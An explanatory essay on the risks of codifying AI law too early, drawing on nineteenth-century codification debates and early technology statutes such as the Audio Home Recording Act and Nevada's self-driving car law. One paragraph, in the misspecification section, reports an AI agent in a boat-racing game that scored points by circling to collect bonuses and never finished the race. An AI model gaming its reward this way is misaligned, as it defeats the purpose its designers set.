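# When codifying AI law too early locks in mistaken assumptions about the technology

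## What does it mean to codify AI law, and how can the timing go wrong?

Codification means putting the law on a whole subject into one systematic statute. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea, Japan and the US state of Colorado have each passed a law specifically on artificial intelligence (AI) that covers many of its uses. Earlier laws mostly dealt with a single problem or industry.

Much of the argument over these laws concerns timing. Lawmakers who act early write definitions and duties for a technology whose abilities and dangers nobody yet understands well. If they misunderstand it, their mistakes stay in force for as long as the statute does. Lawmakers who wait may let people come to harm, and may find that businesses and public services have come to depend on the technology as it is. How serious each risk is depends partly on when the law is enacted, and partly on what kind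 of law it is and who can change it afterwards.

### The layers of law

Anyone who wants to know what the law requires of an AI company has to look in several places.

- Legislatures pass statutes. In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council (the national ministers) do so together, on a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive.
- Agencies write rules under powers that a statute gives them. The nearest EU equivalent is the delegated act, by which the Commission changes or supplements non-essential parts of a statute within limits the statute sets.
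- Standards bodies, whose committees draw heavily on engineers from industry, write technical standards: specifications for how to build or test something. Firms may ignore them, but a statute can give them weight, for instance by presuming that a firm which follows the standard has met its legal duty.
- Regulators, firms and outside experts draw up codes of practice, which describe how to meet a broad duty. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, the kind that sit behind chatbots and can do many different tasks. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites it as an attempt to encourage new safety methods as well as compliance.
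- Courts decide disputes, and in doing so settle what statutes mean. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges have also built whole fields of law case by case, negligence and defamation among them.

When two of these sources conflict, the higher-ranking one prevails, as Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Principles to Rules*, a proposal for regulating the most capable AI systems. An agency or a standards committee can therefore add detail to a statute but cannot override it.

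Statutes are also the slowest layer of law to change. A legislature has time for only a small share of possible subjects, and it may not return to one for a decade or more. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) therefore suggests pairing any new statutory rules on AI with regulators' guidelines, which are easier to amend. The order of speed among the other layers is less clear. Agencies can suffer from ossification, in which accumulated procedure and litigation risk slow the revision of rules, and courts act only when somebody sues and then appeals. The US Supreme Court did not rule on the 1986 federal computer-crime statute until 2021, after lower courts had disagreed about it for decades, as the law professor Gregory Dickinson recounts in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

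Trouble can start when a law that is slow to change depends on a detail that changes faster. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act and tied a graduated set of duties for polluted areas to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over one hour. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the way of measuring it, so the graduated duties in the statute no longer made sense, and a good deal of litigation followed. This problem is called lock-in, in which a rule persists after the assumption behind it has failed because changing the rule is too difficult or expensive.

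### Restating old law and making new law

To "codify" can mean to restate settled law or to write new law. When Sir Mackenzie Chalmers drafted Britain's Sale of Goods Act of 1893, the courts had already worked out the principles, and he had to put them in order. Someone drafting a statute for a new technology has few court decisions to restate, or none. The nineteenth-century disputes over codification were mainly about restatement, while the dispute over AI is mostly about new law, so the older arguments apply only in part. Drafters of an AI statute can be wrong about what AI is, whereas drafters restating settled sales law are unlikely to be wrong about what a sale is, though they may word the code badly.

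Existing law already covers much of what people do with AI. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, repeats Oliver Wendell Holmes's story mocking a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Dickinson argues from the same intuition that fraud is still fraud when committed with a new machine, and that courts applying the general law of negligence, contract and defamation will adapt better than a legislature that tries to guess how the technology will develop.

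Bennett Moses gives legislatures more to do. New technology, on this account, causes four kinds of legal trouble:

- a need for special laws to ban, restrict or encourage it;
- uncertainty about how existing rules apply;
- rules that now catch too much or too little;
- rules whose premise has disappeared.

Only the need for special laws clearly calls for a new statute. Courts can often clear up uncertainty, though not always neatly. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. The appeals court ordered joint control. The state supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the couple's interests instead. The couple went through years of litigation because the law was uncertain, but the trial court's answer did not bind everyone else in the state while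 the higher courts reviewed it.

The term "framework statute" also has two meanings. It can mean a broad law that covers a technology across most of its uses, or a deliberately incomplete one, in which the legislature sets goals, categories and powers and leaves much of the detail to the lower layers. Many AI laws are both, and the two features are easy to confuse, though they have opposite effects on the risk of legislating early. Breadth makes a mistaken assumption more harmful, because the mistake spreads to every use the law covers. Incompleteness makes it less harmful, because more of the content can be changed without going back to the legislature.

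Schuett and colleagues recommend leaving AI law incomplete at first. Lawmakers would begin with principles, such as a duty to make advanced AI systems safe and secure, and regulators would watch closely how developers comply and add specific rules as good practice becomes clear. They acknowledge that this advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that developers know more than regulators, and that developers can live with the uncertainty. They accept that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. They also note that US nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and shifting towards principles from the 1990s. But those regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, and AI regulators don't have that advantage.

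### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawmakers can write precise rules or open-ended duties, which lawyers call "standards" (unrelated to the technical standards that engineers write). A posted speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to create, and in Kaplow's analysis standards take more work for people to interpret and for officials to apply. So a rule is worth the effort of drafting only if enough cases come under it before it goes out of date, which happens sooner when the technology changes fast.

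Most rules work through a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for what the lawmaker cares about. Bennett Moses uses the standard classroom example of a ban on vehicles in a park. The council wants quiet and clean air, and it bans vehicles because a park keeper can recognize one. The ban would cover a silent, clean "bubble car" that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, though there is no good reason to keep it out. It would not cover a noisy "hover car" that flies over the park. This failure of a proxy to track the rule's purpose is called misspecification.

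The best-known proxy for danger in AI law is the training-compute threshold, which applies duties to a model once the number of arithmetic operations used to train it passes a set figure. Officials can count operations far more easily than they can measure danger. Only evidence can show whether the count tracks danger, and the answer can change after the figure becomes law.

Open wording avoids much of this problem, but Schuett and colleagues list its drawbacks: firms get less certainty, regulators find compliance harder to verify and enforcement more expensive, and some of the responsibility for meeting the public goal shifts to firms. Under precise rules, however, firms tick boxes or game the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

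Abstract drafting does not guarantee that a law will last, either. Dickinson notes that Congress tried to write the US Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and later streaming produced disputes that its members had not foreseen. Bennett Moses uses the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's explanation that however carefully someone drafts, a case can always arise that nobody had in mind. The word "mother" was clear enough until in vitro fertilization allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child. Bennett Moses concludes that better wording cannot solve the problem by itself, and that the agencies, courts and law-reform bodies around a statute matter more.

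### The dilemma of control and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the timing problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He held that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it to avoid them, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. In a line that Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) quote in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Collingridge wrote that while change is easy "the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". The car illustrates the problem. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have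 predicted smog or leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, decades later, too many other things depended on the car.

Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's remedy gets less attention than the dilemma. Collingridge thought early forecasting was hopeless and advised making decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and correct it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling also draw out advice that later writers have neglected, such as keeping several technical options open and managing how far a technology becomes entrenched.

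Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it to buy in the early years, when it matters most. In 1908, for example, no one could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Some ability to predict is therefore necessary, and Croy thinks many technologies allow it to some degree.

Experience in the decades after 1980 supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a review of environmental and safety regulation, finds that new technologies often do harm through familiar channels, such as known pollutants, and that regulators have controlled these fairly well, if late. Governments made manufacturers clean up their cars, for example, after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The hard cases are newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people and institutions respond, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to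 define. AI has a lot of the last two, so the dilemma is probably more severe for AI than it was for exhaust fumes. It is less severe for some uses of AI, such as biased hiring tools, which cause a kind of harm that discrimination law has dealt with for decades, although *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* finds weaknesses in that law when the discriminator uses AI.

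Collingridge was writing about technologies, but statutes also become harder to change over time. A law is fairly easy to change in its first months. A few years later, firms have built products and hired staff around its categories, and some of them will defend it. An early statute may keep a harmful technology from becoming entrenched, but the statute may become entrenched itself. Collingridge's test also works for laws: how soon would a mistake show, who could fix it, and at what cost?

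The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of law. It is distinct from Collingridge's dilemma, though *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) and many other works cite the two together. A legislature that could pass a bill in a week would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what to put in the bill. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed a panel of experts on European AI policy, and 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. This is a forecast rather than a measurement, and one comment from the panel called the lag of regulation "an old argument and not universally true".

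Eguiluz and colleagues want early AI law with room to adapt, and offer the EU AI Act as the model. They support the case for regulation with two historical examples. The drug thalidomide left more than 10,000 babies with severe abnormalities before the United States tightened drug testing. In air travel, the odds of dying on a flight were 1 in 25,000 in North America in 1959, compared with about 1 in 29 million on recent American and European flights. These are good examples of regulation working, but weaker examples of early regulation, since the drug law followed the disaster and Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958, decades after airlines began to fly.

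Dickinson concludes that legislatures should rarely write special rules for a technology, because law is slow and a rule against one form of digital deception may be useless by the time it takes effect. This is a reason to avoid narrow, detailed rules, but a weaker reason to avoid a statute that leaves the detail for later. It also doesn't settle whether a legislature should simply wait. That depends on option value, which is what lawmakers gain by putting off a hard-to-reverse decision until they know more.

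### Three assumptions a statute can get wrong

To call a law "too early" is vague until one asks what its drafters could not yet have known. There are three main candidates.

Lawmakers who codify early may be wrong about what the technology is. Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 with hackers and sensitive government machines in mind. Dickinson argues that once computers became common in offices, the act's ban on exceeding "authorized access" could plausibly cover an employee who checked personal email at work.

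Lawmakers may be wrong about where the risk arises. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers with a present impairment. On Bennett Moses's reading of the Supreme Court's decisions, it therefore probably did not protect people whom an employer turned away because a genetic test predicted a future illness.

Lawmakers may also be wrong about whether the institutions and standards the law relies on will be ready. The EU AI Act set a date for its duties on high-risk systems (those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring) before European standards bodies had written the technical standards that would show firms how to comply.

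These mistakes differ in how easily they are noticed and corrected. A wrong assumption about the technology is usually in the definitions, and correcting it affects the whole act because the other provisions depend on those definitions. A wrong guess about where harm arises can go unnoticed for longest, since firms outside the law have no reason to complain and the people it fails may not know why they lost the job. Missing standards become apparent on a date set in the statute. A legislature can usually postpone that date, but doing so penalizes firms that prepared on time and leaves the people the duty was meant to protect without protection. A statute that leaves its details to agencies and standards bodies is less exposed to errors about the technology and its risks, but more exposed to the chance that those bodies will not produce the details.

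## What did the nineteenth-century fights over legal codes show about timing?

Germany and New York both argued for decades over whether to codify their private law, which covers contracts, property, accidents and families. In Germany the argument was openly about timing. The country waited most of a century for its code, so we can see roughly what problems the delay caused and whether it produced a better law. New York rejected its proposed code and California adopted much the same text, which allows a cruder comparison.

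### The dispute of 1814

When Napoleon was defeated in 1814, Germany was divided into separate states whose courts applied a mixture of local statutes, custom, church law and Roman law. That year Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut, a law professor at Heidelberg, published a pamphlet calling for one civil code for all the German states. He later recalled writing it in two weeks at most. Within months Friedrich Carl von Savigny, a professor in Berlin, answered with a short book on whether his age had a "vocation" for legislation. Stern (1914) reprinted both texts for the centenary in *Thibaut und Savigny* and criticized both men.

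Thibaut complained that nobody could know the law. He called native German law an endless jumble of conflicting provisions, and so incomplete that courts had to settle at least ninety questions in a hundred from Roman or church law. Roman law had no agreed text, and in one printed edition the variant readings took up a quarter as much space as the text itself. He counted at least a thousand local rules on who inherits when someone dies without a will, while the Austrian code had dealt with the question for a large empire in a few clear articles.

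He wanted practitioners and scholars from every state to draft the code together. He thought they could finish in two to four years because much of the work was already done in the Prussian, Austrian and French codes. He estimated that it would cost each state about as much as supporting a few famous actors.

Thibaut also wanted the code to be hard to change. Only the joint body that made it could amend it, and the great powers would guarantee it like a treaty, since otherwise individual states would soon make their own changes. He expected little trouble from this, because practice would show so clearly which changes were needed that there would be little disagreement. This was optimistic, because a law shared by several governments takes several governments to revise, which makes the drafters' mistakes harder to correct.

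Savigny thought it would be wrong to write a legal code, by which he meant a state writing down all its existing law and cancelling every other source. He expressly left new laws out of the argument. In his account, law grows out of a people's habits, as its language does, and later out of the work of its lawyers. He accepted that legislators sometimes had to change the law for political reasons, though as sparingly as possible, and he was happy for statutes to settle doubtful points such as time limits.

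Savigny held that no drafter could list all real cases in advance, because they vary without limit. A code could be complete only through leading principles that determined the rest, as two sides of a triangle and the angle between them determine the whole triangle. Each part of the law had such principles, and finding them was among the hardest tasks in legal science. If the drafters did not grasp them, judges would appear to apply the code while deciding by something outside it, and lawyers would study the code and neglect the sources that actually governed. *A Call for Scientific Purity*, a study of legal method, describes the related objection that custom, court decisions and scholarship would continue alongside the code even if the legislator tried to abolish them, so one act of legislation could not unify the law.

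Savigny also worried that a code would lock in one generation's errors by giving them the authority of the state, and that later, better lawyers would then have to work within it. He thought the danger grew with the breadth of the code. He wrote that if his own age made its defects permanent, it would deprive later generations of better law, and nobody could know how much.

Savigny's evidence came from the French civil code of 1804. Four men drafted the basic text in a few months. When the Council of State debated it, the members spent at least four times as long on whether a seller could undo a sale made at far too low a price as on the first two chapters about contracts in general. Savigny thought this was because anyone could follow a question about a bad bargain, while the general theory of contract took training, even though the quality of the code depended far more on the general part.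 This is a good observation about legislatures, but it did less well as a prediction of failure. Stern calls the chapter on existing codes the weakest in the book, and the French code is still in force.

Savigny had a stronger argument when he questioned how much a code would help. Lawsuits in many German states dragged on for years, but he blamed bad court procedure rather than the mixture of laws. Hesse had the same mixture as its neighbours, yet its courts were good and quick.

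Savigny thought a people could write a good code only in the period between its youth and its decline, when it would not need one. In his view, a young people knows its law well but lacks the language to write it down, and a declining people lacks both the knowledge and the language. A code written in between would serve only later generations, like food stored for the winter.

Most German lawyers thought Savigny's argument against a code applied only to 1814. Stern argues that it amounts to opposition at any time, and notes that Savigny declined to say the right conditions would ever arrive. Savigny did tell another critic that a code could do much good under certain conditions, which gives the narrower reading some support. But Stern's reading is stronger, because if the only people able to write a good code are those who don't need one, the right time will never come.

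### What the delay cost

According to Puder (2024), in *Dystopian or Not*, Savigny's side got its way for the rest of the century. This is weak evidence of who had the better argument, because a code was unlikely in any case. Schmidt (2012), in *Codification*, attributes the delay mainly to politics: Germany was not a single country, and the monarchs who returned to power after Napoleon saw codification as a threat to their authority. Savigny himself wrote in 1816 that nobody could seriously believe a code would have come about even if no one had objected.

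The political explanation fits other countries too. *Codification* (Zimmermann, 2012) links the great codes to the rise of the modern state and governments' desire for unity. The main draftsman of the French code wanted no more Bretons, Alsatians or Provençals, only Frenchmen. Governments mostly enacted codes when they wanted to build a nation and had the power to legislate for it, whether or not legal scholars were ready.

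The German states united in 1871, and in December 1873 a constitutional amendment gave the new empire power over all civil law. Work on the German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB) began in 1874. A first commission published its draft in 1888, and a second began revising it in 1890. The code became law on 18 August 1896 and took effect on 1 January 1900. Drafting and enactment took twenty-two years, while Thibaut had estimated two to four.

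The drafters of the BGB had the developed legal scholarship that Savigny had found missing in 1814. In the decades between, his followers had turned the Roman texts into an orderly system of doctrine, and Bernhard Windscheid, who wrote the standard textbook, sat on the first commission. Schmidt considers the BGB and the Swiss code of 1907 the most mature codes of their kind because scholars had prepared them so thoroughly.

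Some of the improvement came from publishing a draft, which took far less effort than eighty years of scholarship. Under the 1888 draft, someone who bought a building could evict the tenants despite their leases. After a public outcry, the second commission reversed the rule.

The harm done by the wait is harder to establish, because neither Thibaut nor Savigny had figures for it. Thibaut cited an earlier writer who had found at least 133 disputed questions about which state's law applied when dealings crossed a border, and Germans lived with many such questions until 1900. Savigny replied that there was no experience of differences in law hurting trade.

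Merchants did not have to wait for a national civil code, because the German states agreed on a common commercial code in 1861. Trade therefore got uniform law where it needed it most, while a family with an inheritance in two states waited another thirty-nine years. So the delay probably did less harm than Thibaut feared, and the harm fell on people with less influence. Even the BGB did not make the law fully uniform. Zimmermann notes that close to a hundred articles of the act that introduced it left subjects to the individual states.

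### Did the late code avoid mistakes?

The drafters of the German Civil Code knew they could not foresee everything, and Zimmermann notes that they deliberately left many questions to courts and scholars. They left other gaps by accident. The code dealt with debtors who performed late and those who could not perform at all, but in 1902 the Berlin lawyer Hermann Staub pointed out that it had no general rule for a debtor who performed badly and did damage, such as a merchant whose lamp fuel explodes in the buyer's shop. The courts soon accepted a remedy that Staub derived from the rest of the code.

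Another gap appeared in 1911, when rolls of linoleum fell on a customer in a department store before she had bought anything. Under the code's accident rules, the store could escape liability by showing that it had chosen and supervised its employee carefully. The *Reichsgericht*, then Germany's highest civil court, held that the store already owed her a duty of care like that under a contract, because she had come to buy. Parliament wrote both doctrines into the code in a major reform that took effect in 2002, about a century after lawyers had found the gaps. Litigants had not suffered much from the outdated text in the meantime, because judges were already applying the new doctrines.

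The family provisions turned out worse. They gave a husband the final say in all matters of married life, and normally the management of his wife's property. Women's organizations protested before parliament voted. The West German constitution of 1949 guaranteed equal rights and let conflicting laws stand only until the end of March 1953. Parliament missed that deadline, and the reform took effect in 1958. More decades of legal science would hardly have prevented this mistake, because the legislators had heard the objection and rejected it.

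Hyperinflation severely tested the German code in 1923. German law let borrowers repay a debt with the same number of marks they owed, whatever those marks would buy, so a pre-war mortgage could be repaid in paper money. By November 1923 one US dollar cost 4.2 trillion marks, and savers who had lent on mortgages stood to lose almost everything they had lent. On 28 November the Reichsgericht applied section 242 of the code, which requires debtors to perform in good faith, taking account of ordinary usage. The court held that lawmakers had not foreseen a collapse on this scale when they wrote the currency laws, and that good faith prevailed where those laws conflicted with it. Courts could then increase old debts to nearer their real value.

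The drafters of 1896 had assumed a stable currency, probably without noticing. They had also written one open-ended sentence, which let judges correct the assumption without waiting for parliament. But the correction came after most of the damage. Creditors could not know how much they would recover until a decree of February 1924 set the rate for mortgages at 15 per cent of their gold value, which a statute of 1925 raised to 25 per cent.

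Open wording also left judges to decide a large question of economic policy, and it can serve bad purposes just as well. After 1933, German courts used the code's general clauses to read Nazi ideology into private law, including to strip Jews of their contractual rights. A later section covers how to write such clauses and keep them in check.

Stern, writing in 1914, held that the BGB's success refuted Savigny in so far as he opposed codes altogether. Defenders of codes still use this argument. Schmidt reports that they cite the long lives of the French, Austrian and German codes to show that codification need not ossify the law. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a code can stay in force for two centuries because its drafters got things right or because courts have learned to work around it. Schmidt notes that the few articles on accidents in the French code now have hardly any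 practical importance, because the answers are in the case law. Both reasons help explain why the German code has lasted.

### Field's code in New York and California

David Dudley Field, a New York lawyer, wanted the legislature to write down all of the state's common law. His code of civil procedure, the rules for conducting a lawsuit, passed in 1848, and Schmidt notes that many other states copied it. He finished his civil code in 1865. The legislature passed it in 1879 and again in 1882, but Governor Lucius Robinson vetoed it the first time and Governor Alonzo Cornell vetoed it the second.

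The best-known case against Field's code is *The Proposed Codification of Our Common Law* (1884), which James C. Carter, a leading member of the New York bar, wrote for the city's bar association. It appeared after the vetoes, so it cannot explain them, but it gave arguments to the opponents who defeated Field's further attempts during the 1880s.

Carter argued, much as Savigny had, that private law grows out of custom. His sharper argument was that a judge decides a dispute after seeing the facts, while the author of a code writes rules for dealings that nobody has seen yet. When a new kind of dispute comes along, the next judge can say that the earlier ruling did not cover it, but a judge must apply a code's rule even if it fits badly. Carter did not object to statutes on public matters such as the organization of government.

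Field answered that judges were already writing the law, in hundreds of volumes that only lawyers could search, and that a legislature could just as well write it in one book and correct it when it proved wrong. Some of the intensity on both sides came from self-interest, since lawyers made their living by knowing those volumes. The weakness in Field's reply was that he assumed legislatures do correct their codes.

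California adopted a version of Field's civil code in 1872. The state was young and had far fewer decided cases than New York, so it had less to lose and more to gain from borrowing a finished text. In the 1880s the California law professor John Norton Pomeroy urged the courts to read the code as a statement of the common law, which judges could keep developing unless the wording plainly forbade it. The courts mostly followed his advice, so the code locked in the law less than might have been expected.

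In the nineteenth century an injured person who was even slightly careless usually recovered nothing, and section 1714 of California's 1872 civil code seemed to adopt that rule. By the 1970s many lawyers thought it unjust. In *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) California's supreme court replaced it with a rule that reduces damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. The court reasoned that the legislators of 1872 had not meant to stop the courts from developing the law. New York, which had no civil code, made the same change by statute that year.

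This is one rule in two states, so it proves little, but it counts against the strong claims on both sides. New York managed without a code, and California's code did not hold it back, though Carter would have predicted that it would. But California avoided this because its judges were willing to treat the code as less binding than an ordinary statute, and a legislature cannot count on that.

### What carries over to AI

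Savigny's argument did not cover new law, and an AI statute is mostly new law. He feared that German drafters in 1814 would misstate legal material going back nearly thirteen centuries, to the compilations of the emperor Justinian. That fear barely applies to AI. Carter's point about unseen dealings applies more strongly to AI than it did in New York, and it reappears in modern arguments for leaving AI to the courts.

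The other great difference is that sales, leases and mortgages stayed much the same while scholars studied them, so eighty years of work on Roman contract law accumulated. Work on AI accumulates only in part. What researchers learn about how people suffer from a wrongful refusal of credit will probably still hold in ten years, but what they learn about a particular model's abilities may be obsolete within months. A legislature that waits will therefore not automatically know more about the technology it wants to regulate. This weakens the case for writing model-specific detail into a statute at least as much as it weakens the case for waiting.

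Delay may also do more harm with AI than it did with German law in 1814. That law was a mess, but courts could find some answer in it to every dispute, and Thibaut complained that getting one was expensive and uncertain. For some uses of AI, there may be no existing rule for courts to apply.

No age could pass Savigny's test for when a legal code was timely, and "wait until the technology settles down" can easily become the same kind of test for AI law. Anyone who wants to postpone an AI statute should be able to say what evidence would end the delay.

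Waiting can resolve ignorance about the technology, such as whether a compute threshold picks out the dangerous models, but it will not resolve disagreements about values, such as whether a rejected job applicant deserves an explanation. After eighty years of legal science, the drafters of the BGB still did not accept that wives should have equal rights. Legislators can settle questions of value early with little risk that the technology will overtake their decisions, though they may still decide badly.

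Savigny's remark about the French Council of State also applies, worryingly, to parliaments debating technology. Members discuss the examples they can picture and pass quickly over the general provisions. In an AI statute, those provisions include the definitions, where a mistake affects more of the law than it would anywhere else.

The German commercial code of 1861 suggests starting with the field where uniform rules are most urgent and agreement is easiest, and leaving the general code until later. Schmidt gives similar advice for today, saying that new and unexplored areas of law often do better in special statutes at first, and that a legislature can bring them into the code once they are understood. This is probably the codification debate's most useful lesson for AI, but it has a drawback. Schmidt also describes how special statutes multiply around the civil codes, with their own principles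 and vocabulary, until people can no longer find their way, which was Thibaut's complaint in 1814.

Smits (2014), in *On the vocation of our age against codification*, goes further and argues that the time for civil codes has passed. European directives, technical standards and companies' codes of conduct now make up so much of the law that citizens cannot learn their rights and duties from a single systematic text. This is a serious objection to a statute meant to contain all the law on AI, but a much weaker one to a framework statute that gives a regulator its powers and is designed to be supplemented by standards and codes of practice.

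## Which early technology statutes rested on wrong assumptions, and what became of them?

Unlike the drafters of the German and Californian codes, legislatures that write early statutes for a new technology have to guess what they are regulating, and several of their guesses were wrong. An agency or a court corrected some of these mistakes quickly, so they did little harm, but others are still in the statutes.

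### How a rule comes to miss its purpose

In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock borrow their account of such mistakes from AI safety research. Researchers in that field distinguish between what a designer wants from a system, the goal the designer writes down, and what the finished system does. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by finishing the race quickly. The agent scored higher by driving in tight circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, sometimes caught fire, and never finished the race.

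A law has three levels: its purpose, its text, and its effect once officials and courts apply it. The text of a misspecified rule relies on a proxy that keeps the rule's effect from serving its purpose. Ambiguity is a different fault, since judges can argue for years about whether a bicycle is a "vehicle" and still reach sensible results. A good rule can also miss some cases, as a speed limit does when it allows dangerous driving below the limit.

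Winter and Bullock think laws on new technologies are especially prone to misspecification, and they describe two ways it happens. An overconfident legislature may base a law on a specific prediction and miss what actually develops. Or a legislature may have only a vague idea of what it wants to stop and write a law that covers far too much. Their example of vagueness is the federal computer-crime statute, which they sum up as a ban on doing bad things with a computer.

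The theory's weak point is that nobody can call a rule misspecified without knowing its purpose, and Winter and Bullock accept that the full purpose may be impossible to discover. This difficulty matters for the case they treat as the clearest failure.

### Digital tape and the MP3 player

Record companies and makers of recording equipment argued for years about whether people could legally copy music at home. Digital recording made the argument more urgent because a digital copy of a copy sounds as good as the original. Congress settled the matter with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which let consumers copy music for private use. In return, makers of digital recorders had to pay royalties and build in a system that limited copies of copies.

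Congress assumed that people would do this copying on dedicated machines, above all digital audio tape recorders, and wrote that assumption into the act's definitions. The duties applied only to a "digital audio recording device", which had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording". Such a recording had to be an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. The definition also excluded any object "in which one or more computer programs are fixed", which describes almost every computer hard drive.

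Digital tape never caught on in American homes. Meanwhile, the MP3 format shrank music files to about a twelfth of their size, small enough to send over the internet. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a cassette-sized player that copied MP3 files from a computer, and the record companies' trade association sued. The trial court refused to block sales, but it did not accept that hard drives fell outside the act, reasoning that any manufacturer could then evade the law by passing the music through a computer first.

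The appeals court followed the act's literal wording. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (1999), Judge O’Scannlain conceded that the trial court might be right about the consequences, but wrote that the act seemed "expressly designed to create this loophole". The ruling meant that the act did not cover the way most people would soon be copying music, less than seven years after Congress passed it.

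Winter and Bullock blame Congress for building a law around one product that few people had bought. Their criticism is fair, but Congress had considered computers. The Senate report on the bill said that a typical personal computer would not count as a recording device. Diamond told the court, citing an affidavit from someone who had taken part in the negotiations, that the computer industry had accepted the bill in return for the exclusion of computers. If so, Congress made the deal knowingly, and its mistake was to think that computers would stay marginal to home music.

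The purpose of the act is also disputed. Winter and Bullock take it from a passage in the Senate report about preventing serial digital copying, and by that measure the act failed completely. O'Scannlain took it from another passage in the same report, about protecting people's right to copy music for private use, and by that measure the Rio was exactly what Congress had wanted to allow. Wider wording would have brought in the royalties, but it would not have made the copying controls work on the Rio, because MP3 files generally lacked the codes that the controls relied on.

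Congress has never fixed the definition. About twenty years after the Rio case, another federal court applied the same exclusion to car music systems, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in love with my car and the digital audio recording device*. The plaintiff had pointed out that one part of the hard drive held only sounds, but the court considered the whole disk.

### Nevada's driverless cars

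In June 2011 Nevada became the first US state to authorize self-driving cars. The law professor Ryan Calo thought such cars were probably already legal, since no law prohibited them (*Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, 2011). The statute removed the doubt and required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write detailed rules.

Nevada's law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that "uses artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a human operator's active intervention, and artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings" (Blackman, 2012, *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law*). The drafters assumed that a car either drives itself or doesn't. But in 2011 many new cars could already brake, park or keep their distance on their own for a few seconds at a time,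 and commentators pointed out that the law seemed to cover them too.

A court might have disagreed, because emergency braking does not use satellite positioning. But requiring satellite positioning could also have excluded a fully self-driving car that navigated by other means, so the definition was poor on either reading.

Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles corrected the definition by regulation. The *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012) listed driver-assistance features, from blind-spot warnings to parking assistance, and counted a car with these features as autonomous only if it could also do all the driving without a person controlling or continuously monitoring it. The regulation took effect on 1 March 2012. The section of the statute that contained the definition took effect the same day, according to the Nevada Legislature's history of *AB511* (2011), so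 the definition never applied without the correction.

The legislature amended the definition in June 2013, fifteen months after the department had dealt with the problem. The new definition repeated the department's list of excluded features almost word for word. Winter and Bullock overstate the change when they write that the legislature had to repeal its law to avoid in effect banning most new cars. At a hearing that March, a representative of the car manufacturers said that the new bill came out of the department's regulations and more recent laws in Florida and California (*Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation*, 2013). The bill also covered other matters, such as who is liable when somebody converts an ordinary car into a self-driving one.

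In 2017 the legislature replaced the definition again. *Chapter 482A* of Nevada's statutes now refers to the levels of automation in a document from the engineering body SAE International, and the department can adopt later versions of that document by regulation. Nevada had three definitions in six years, but the changes caused little trouble because car manufacturers wanted the first correction and nobody had built a business around the old wording.

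### Export limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of very powerful computers, which other governments might have used to design missiles and nuclear weapons. These limits were regulations, so officials could change them without a new statute. They defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and in 1991 the limit was 195 million operations per second.

As ordinary computers grew faster, the limit began to cover machines that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere. According to Winter and Bullock, the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three times in 2000, to 20,000, 28,000 and finally 85,000. By then the limit was more than 400 times its 1991 level.

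The regulation assumed that a fixed number would stay meaningful for some years and that computing power came in single machines. Officials could correct the first assumption by raising the number. The second failed in the late 1990s, when engineers learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. A foreign government could then get past any limit by buying enough machines below it. Officials kept the old measure until 2006, when they adopted a different one based on trillions of calculations per second. Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which the limits had little connection with their purpose.

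This case weakens the idea that flexible rules solve the problem. Officials revised the number six times in seven years, but for years they kept the same measure, though it had become the real problem. Raising a number is easy because everyone already agrees on what it measures, while replacing the measure means working out again what makes a computer dangerous. The training-compute thresholds in today's AI laws, which a later section examines, could face the same difficulty.

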